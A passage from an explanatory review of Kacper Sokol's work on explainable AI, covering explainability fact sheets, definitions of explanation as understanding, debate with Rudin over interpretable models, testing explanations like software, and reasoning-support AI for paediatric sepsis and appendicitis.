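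It is harder to say how experts would do, because neither of the RMIT experiments tested clinicians or loan officers at work. A doctor who uses a tool every day has time to learn its limits and knows enough medicine to reject an absurd conclusion. The same knowledge could also make a plausible but unsupported conclusion more convincing. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists, so technical training does not fully protect against mistakes. Neither experiment measured whether reading an explanation correctly leads to better decisions.

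## Frameworks and arguments about explanation and medical AI

Sokol has also written conceptual papers, without experiments, about what makes an explanation good. The early ones concern the properties of explanation methods, while the later ones pay more attention to the people who use them. By 2025 he was arguing that medical AI should help doctors think instead of giving them a verdict and a justification.

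### A checklist for explanation methods

Developers of explanation methods don't always discover or disclose the limitations, which makes the methods hard to compare. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed that every method should come with a standard description, much like the nutrition label on food. They collected 36 properties from the literature and grouped them under five headings:

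- Functional: which models and data the method works with, and how much computation it needs.
- Operational: how people use the method and what they need to know beforehand.
- Usability: whether the explanation suits its reader, for instance by being truthful, brief and possible to act on.
- Safety: whether explanations leak private data or trade secrets, and whether they are stable.
- Validation: which user studies and computational tests the developers have run.

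"Explainability Fact Sheets" includes a completed sheet for LIME as an example. One safety entry explains that LIME's explanations vary from run to run. A large enough sample might solve the problem, but LIME comes with no guidance on how large the sample should be. A bank that read this entry would know to run LIME several times before using it to explain a loan refusal to an applicant.

Sokol and Flach argue that LIME's developers could have avoided some of its problems with such a list. That is plausible, but the sheets are voluntary, and developers would usually fill in their own. Some properties also conflict, since a simpler explanation may be less faithful to the model. Others have no agreed measure. A reader can use a sheet to find a method's weaknesses, but still has to decide which matter.

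### Explanation as understanding

Two years later, Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, defined explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". They expressed the idea as

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)

where the vertical bar means "given". Someone gets accurate information about a model (transparency) and works out what it means (reasoning), using what they already know. The formula is shorthand, not something anyone can calculate. For example, a list of a linear model's weights might explain a loan decision to a statistician, who knows that the weights are only comparable if the features are on the same scale. The same list would explain very little to most applicants. On this definition, the bank has not explained its decision until the applicant understands it.

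Sokol and Flach accept simplified explanations as long as they suit the reader's purpose, which determines how much understanding is enough. Most people can use a light switch without knowing anything about circuits, but an electrician needs to know more. Similarly, a map of an underground railway distorts distances, but passengers can still use it to get to the right station.

Sokol and Flach suggest testing understanding as teachers do, by asking people questions that go beyond what the explanation states, because a student can memorise a textbook without being able to solve a new problem. Asking people if they are satisfied with an explanation is not enough, because they tend to overestimate how well they understand. This was a change of emphasis from the bLIMEy paper, since Sokol and Flach now wanted researchers to test explanations on people in realistic settings.

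### Rudin and the case for interpretable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using opaque models for important decisions because post-hoc explanations can be wrong. As Sokol and Flach describe her argument, an interpretable model can often predict as well as an opaque one, given enough work on the data and features. Rudin also criticised a popular chart in which accuracy falls as transparency rises, because it had no scale and no supporting data.

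Sokol and Flach largely agreed for tabular data, such as loan applications. They were less convinced about images and sound, where neural networks perform better. They also pointed out that some organisations depend on old or proprietary models that they cannot rebuild, so a post-hoc explanation is the only kind available.

In their 2023 paper, Sokol and Vogt raised the separate problem that people may not understand an interpretable model either. Rudin defines interpretability by the model's form, which has to respect what experts know about the field. For example, a bank could require that missing more payments never improves an applicant's chances of approval. The designers can then check that the model behaves sensibly and tell others how it works. Sokol and Vogt think high-stakes uses need this kind of model, but argue that the definition assumes a reader with technical knowledge.

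Sokol and Vogt give the example of a decision tree so large that nobody can understand it as a whole, even though anyone can follow a single path through it. They also describe a short linear model whose arithmetic is simple but whose inputs are numbers produced by a neural network, and no one knows what those numbers represent. Even a small tree can mislead people. They cite an experiment by Andrew Bell and colleagues in which people tended to assume that the feature at the top of a tree was the most important, which is not necessarily true.

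Sokol and Vogt disagree with Rudin on a narrow point. Rudin had already noted that a transparent model can become too large to understand, and that people might then see only the relevant part of it. But her definition concerns whether experts can check the model, whereas Sokol and Vogt also ask who the explanation is for and who interprets it.

An algorithm can do that work. For instance, to explain why a large decision tree led to a loan refusal, a program can find a neighbouring leaf that leads to approval and show the applicant what differs. The explanation is literally post-hoc because the program runs after training, but it comes directly from the model, so it is accurate. A LIME explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate surrogate model. Sokol and Vogt conclude that the source of an explanation matters more than its timing.

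This conclusion complicates the paper's subtitle, in which transparency is "necessary but insufficient" for comprehensibility. Sokol and Vogt accept that a counterfactual can accurately describe an opaque model, although it covers only one case. Transparency is therefore necessary only in the broad sense of the 2021 definition, which includes both accurate information about what a model does and a view of its inner workings.

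### Testing the parts separately

If the success of an explanation depends on both the model and the audience, researchers have to test both. In their 2024 paper, Sokol and Vogt reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations and found five faults:

- The results conflict. Depending on the study, explanations help people, make no difference or make them worse at the task.
- Researchers often ignore the context, such as who needs the explanation and what for.
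- They treat an explanation as a single message, although people usually come to understand things through a back-and-forth exchange.
- They test each tool as a whole, although tools like LIME consist of separate parts.
- They rarely consider whether the model itself is any good. An accurate explanation of a bad model can still give people false ideas about the world.

Sokol and Vogt propose asking separately whether the information about the model is correct and whether people receive it in a form that works for them. A correct explanation is wasted if it confuses people, but a wrong one that is clear and convincing is dangerous. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the model refused the loan because of missed payments, when it relied on the applicant's postcode. The applicant might spend a year improving their payment record for nothing, and a regulator could miss a case of discrimination.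 A customer satisfaction survey would not detect the problem, since people can find even an empty explanation persuasive.

They compare their approach to software testing. Programmers test each component alone (unit tests), then groups of components (integration tests), then the complete program (system tests), and finally whether it meets users' needs (acceptance tests). For a tool that explains loan decisions, a unit test might check whether the surrogate matches the bank's model. An integration test might check whether the surrogate and the income ranges together give the same result on every run. A system test would cover everything from the application to the finished letter, and an acceptance test would check whether applicants can use the letter. If applicants are confused, the earlier tests help identify which part is responsible.

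Sokol and Vogt say that a new algorithm for generating counterfactuals needs only computational tests, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly on people. This is hard to reconcile with their warning, in the same paper, that the results of user studies often don't carry over from one context to another.

When a bank switches to a faster algorithm but sends the same kind of letter to the same kind of applicant, another user study may add little. But a hospital could not rely on the bank's study. Even at the bank, the new algorithm might list five changes instead of one, which would make the letter harder to follow. Sokol and Vogt would check properties like this by computation, but someone first has to find out how many changes people can cope with.

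The phrase "thoroughly tested" also seems too generous. Participants in the RMIT studies often misread counterfactuals. The exemption makes sense only where researchers have already tested the same format on a similar audience.

### Medical AI that supports reasoning

Researchers have developed far more medical AI models than hospitals use, including some that match or beat doctors on benchmarks. In a 2025 Perspective in *npj Digital Medicine*, Sokol and colleagues mainly blame the way researchers choose and design these models. Researchers often pick a task because the data are available and the results are easy to score, such as predicting how long a patient will stay in intensive care. Some models also treat a laboratory result as available when staff take the sample, although the doctor will not see it until later. Such models can do well on old records but cannot work in real time.

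Another problem is that many models use measurements from only one moment. A patient who is recovering and one who is getting worse may briefly have identical measurements, so such a model makes the same prediction for both, even though one is almost ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care.

The best-known successes of medical AI, such as detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina, involve self-contained tasks where the wider context matters less. These successes are also in visual specialities, where Sokol and colleagues note that doctors already make diagnostic errors in only 1% to 2% of cases, compared with around 15% in many other areas of medicine.

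The paper distinguishes three levels of AI involvement. With autonomy, the AI completes a task by itself, and people use or monitor the result. With assistance, it offers a diagnosis or recommendation that the doctor accepts or rejects. With augmentation, the doctor does the task and the AI supports their thinking, for example by setting out the options and their likely consequences. The right level can differ between steps, so a hospital might automate the collection of measurements but leave the choice of treatment to the doctor. Sokol and colleagues favour augmentation where there is no single correct answer.

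Their main example is sepsis in children. Sepsis occurs when the body injures itself in response to an infection, and it kills an estimated ten million or more people a year. The current criteria for children require signs of organ dysfunction and a confirmed or suspected infection. In practice, "suspected" means a doctor has ordered a test for microbes, and doctors order too many of these tests. A model trained on such records would partly learn the doctors' habits, including their mistakes.

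Treatment is just as uncertain. Sepsis can develop very quickly in children, so doctors often give antibiotics before they know whether there is a bacterial infection. Many patients receive antibiotics they don't need or take them for too long, and some estimates put the share at over 98% for newborns. Overuse has long-term dangers, such as resistant bacteria, but doctors can easily discount these when a child may be dying.

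Sokol and colleagues propose an AI that would help the doctor simulate what could happen next, rather than recommend for or against antibiotics. If a test result is missing, the AI would show how the illness might develop for each possible result and how likely each course is. The doctor could then compare treatments and look for one that works reasonably well in most of these scenarios. The aim is to counter the common errors of sticking to a first impression and settling on a diagnosis before considering all the evidence.

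Sokol and colleagues did not build such a tool, and their paper contains no new data. They give good reasons to doubt that accuracy alone will get AI into hospitals, but they do not show that simulations would lead to better decisions. The simulations would also have to be correct. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients more aggressively, so a model trained on hospital records could easily predict that a treatment causes harm just because the sickest patients received it.

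### What the doctor needs to understand

The Perspective favours ante-hoc interpretable models, as the 2023 paper did, but it also says that a model's inner workings can remain opaque to the doctors who use it. This seems odd, since Sokol and Vogt had criticised others for overlooking the audience. Sokol and colleagues compare AI to an MRI scanner, which doctors rely on without knowing the physics because manufacturers, regulators and trained staff make sure that it works.

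The two papers are compatible if different people need to understand different things. Engineers and regulators would inspect the model itself, while doctors would need to understand its output and know when not to rely on it. This arrangement depends heavily on the inspectors. The comparison with a scanner is also limited, because a predictive model can work well at the hospital where its developers trained it and poorly at another with different patients.

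External validation tests for this problem by trying a model on patients from outside the group its developers used. Vogt's group in Zurich has worked with German hospitals on models for appendicitis in children. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Diagnosis, Management and Severity* (Marcinkevics, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2021) used data from 430 patients aged up to 18, including their medical history, laboratory results and ultrasound findings. Sokol was not involved in that study, but he is the second author of *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025), which tested models for the same three tasks and was published with doctors from Regensburg and Düsseldorf. Such a study can show whether a model's predictions are accurate for patients elsewhere, but not whether doctors make better decisions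 with them.

### How doctors used AI information about sepsis

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the Perspective's proposal in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study from Pittsburgh. They cite the Perspective among works arguing that AI should support reasoning and not only the final decision. They agree that existing tools have not caught on, and report that no hospital has adopted any of the AI systems that recommend sepsis treatments.

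The researchers first observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while choosing treatments for four complex patients taken from real hospital records. Each doctor had AI information for only three of the patients. The AI looked for similar past patients and, depending on the version, showed information such as what was unusual about the case, what other doctors had done or which treatment it recommended.

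Merely mentioning an option had a large effect. For one patient, a man in his seventies who possibly had too much fluid in his body, every AI display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid). Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. This supports the idea that AI can widen the range of options doctors consider, but it also means a badly chosen suggestion could do harm. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the AI improved decisions, and the groups were small.

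One version resembled the simulations that Sokol and colleagues propose. The doctor selected a treatment and saw how similar patients had fared with it. Some doctors found this useful for choosing between two reasonable plans, and one was reassured that the choice had made little difference to survival. But the tool gave no prediction if fewer than 10 of the 100 most similar patients had received the treatment. One doctor said it could have been the most useful version, but "it just never really provided an answer". A simulator that learns from past patients would have the same problem with unusual treatments, which doctors know least about.

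The doctors also rarely compared several plans in the way the Perspective recommends. When they were unsure, they often gave a small amount of treatment, such as a little fluid, and watched how the patient responded. For routine decisions that guidelines already cover, they wanted the AI only to confirm what they were doing. They were more interested in its help with complex cases, but doubted that it could take everything relevant into account in those cases. They preferred concrete figures about similar patients to general recommendations.
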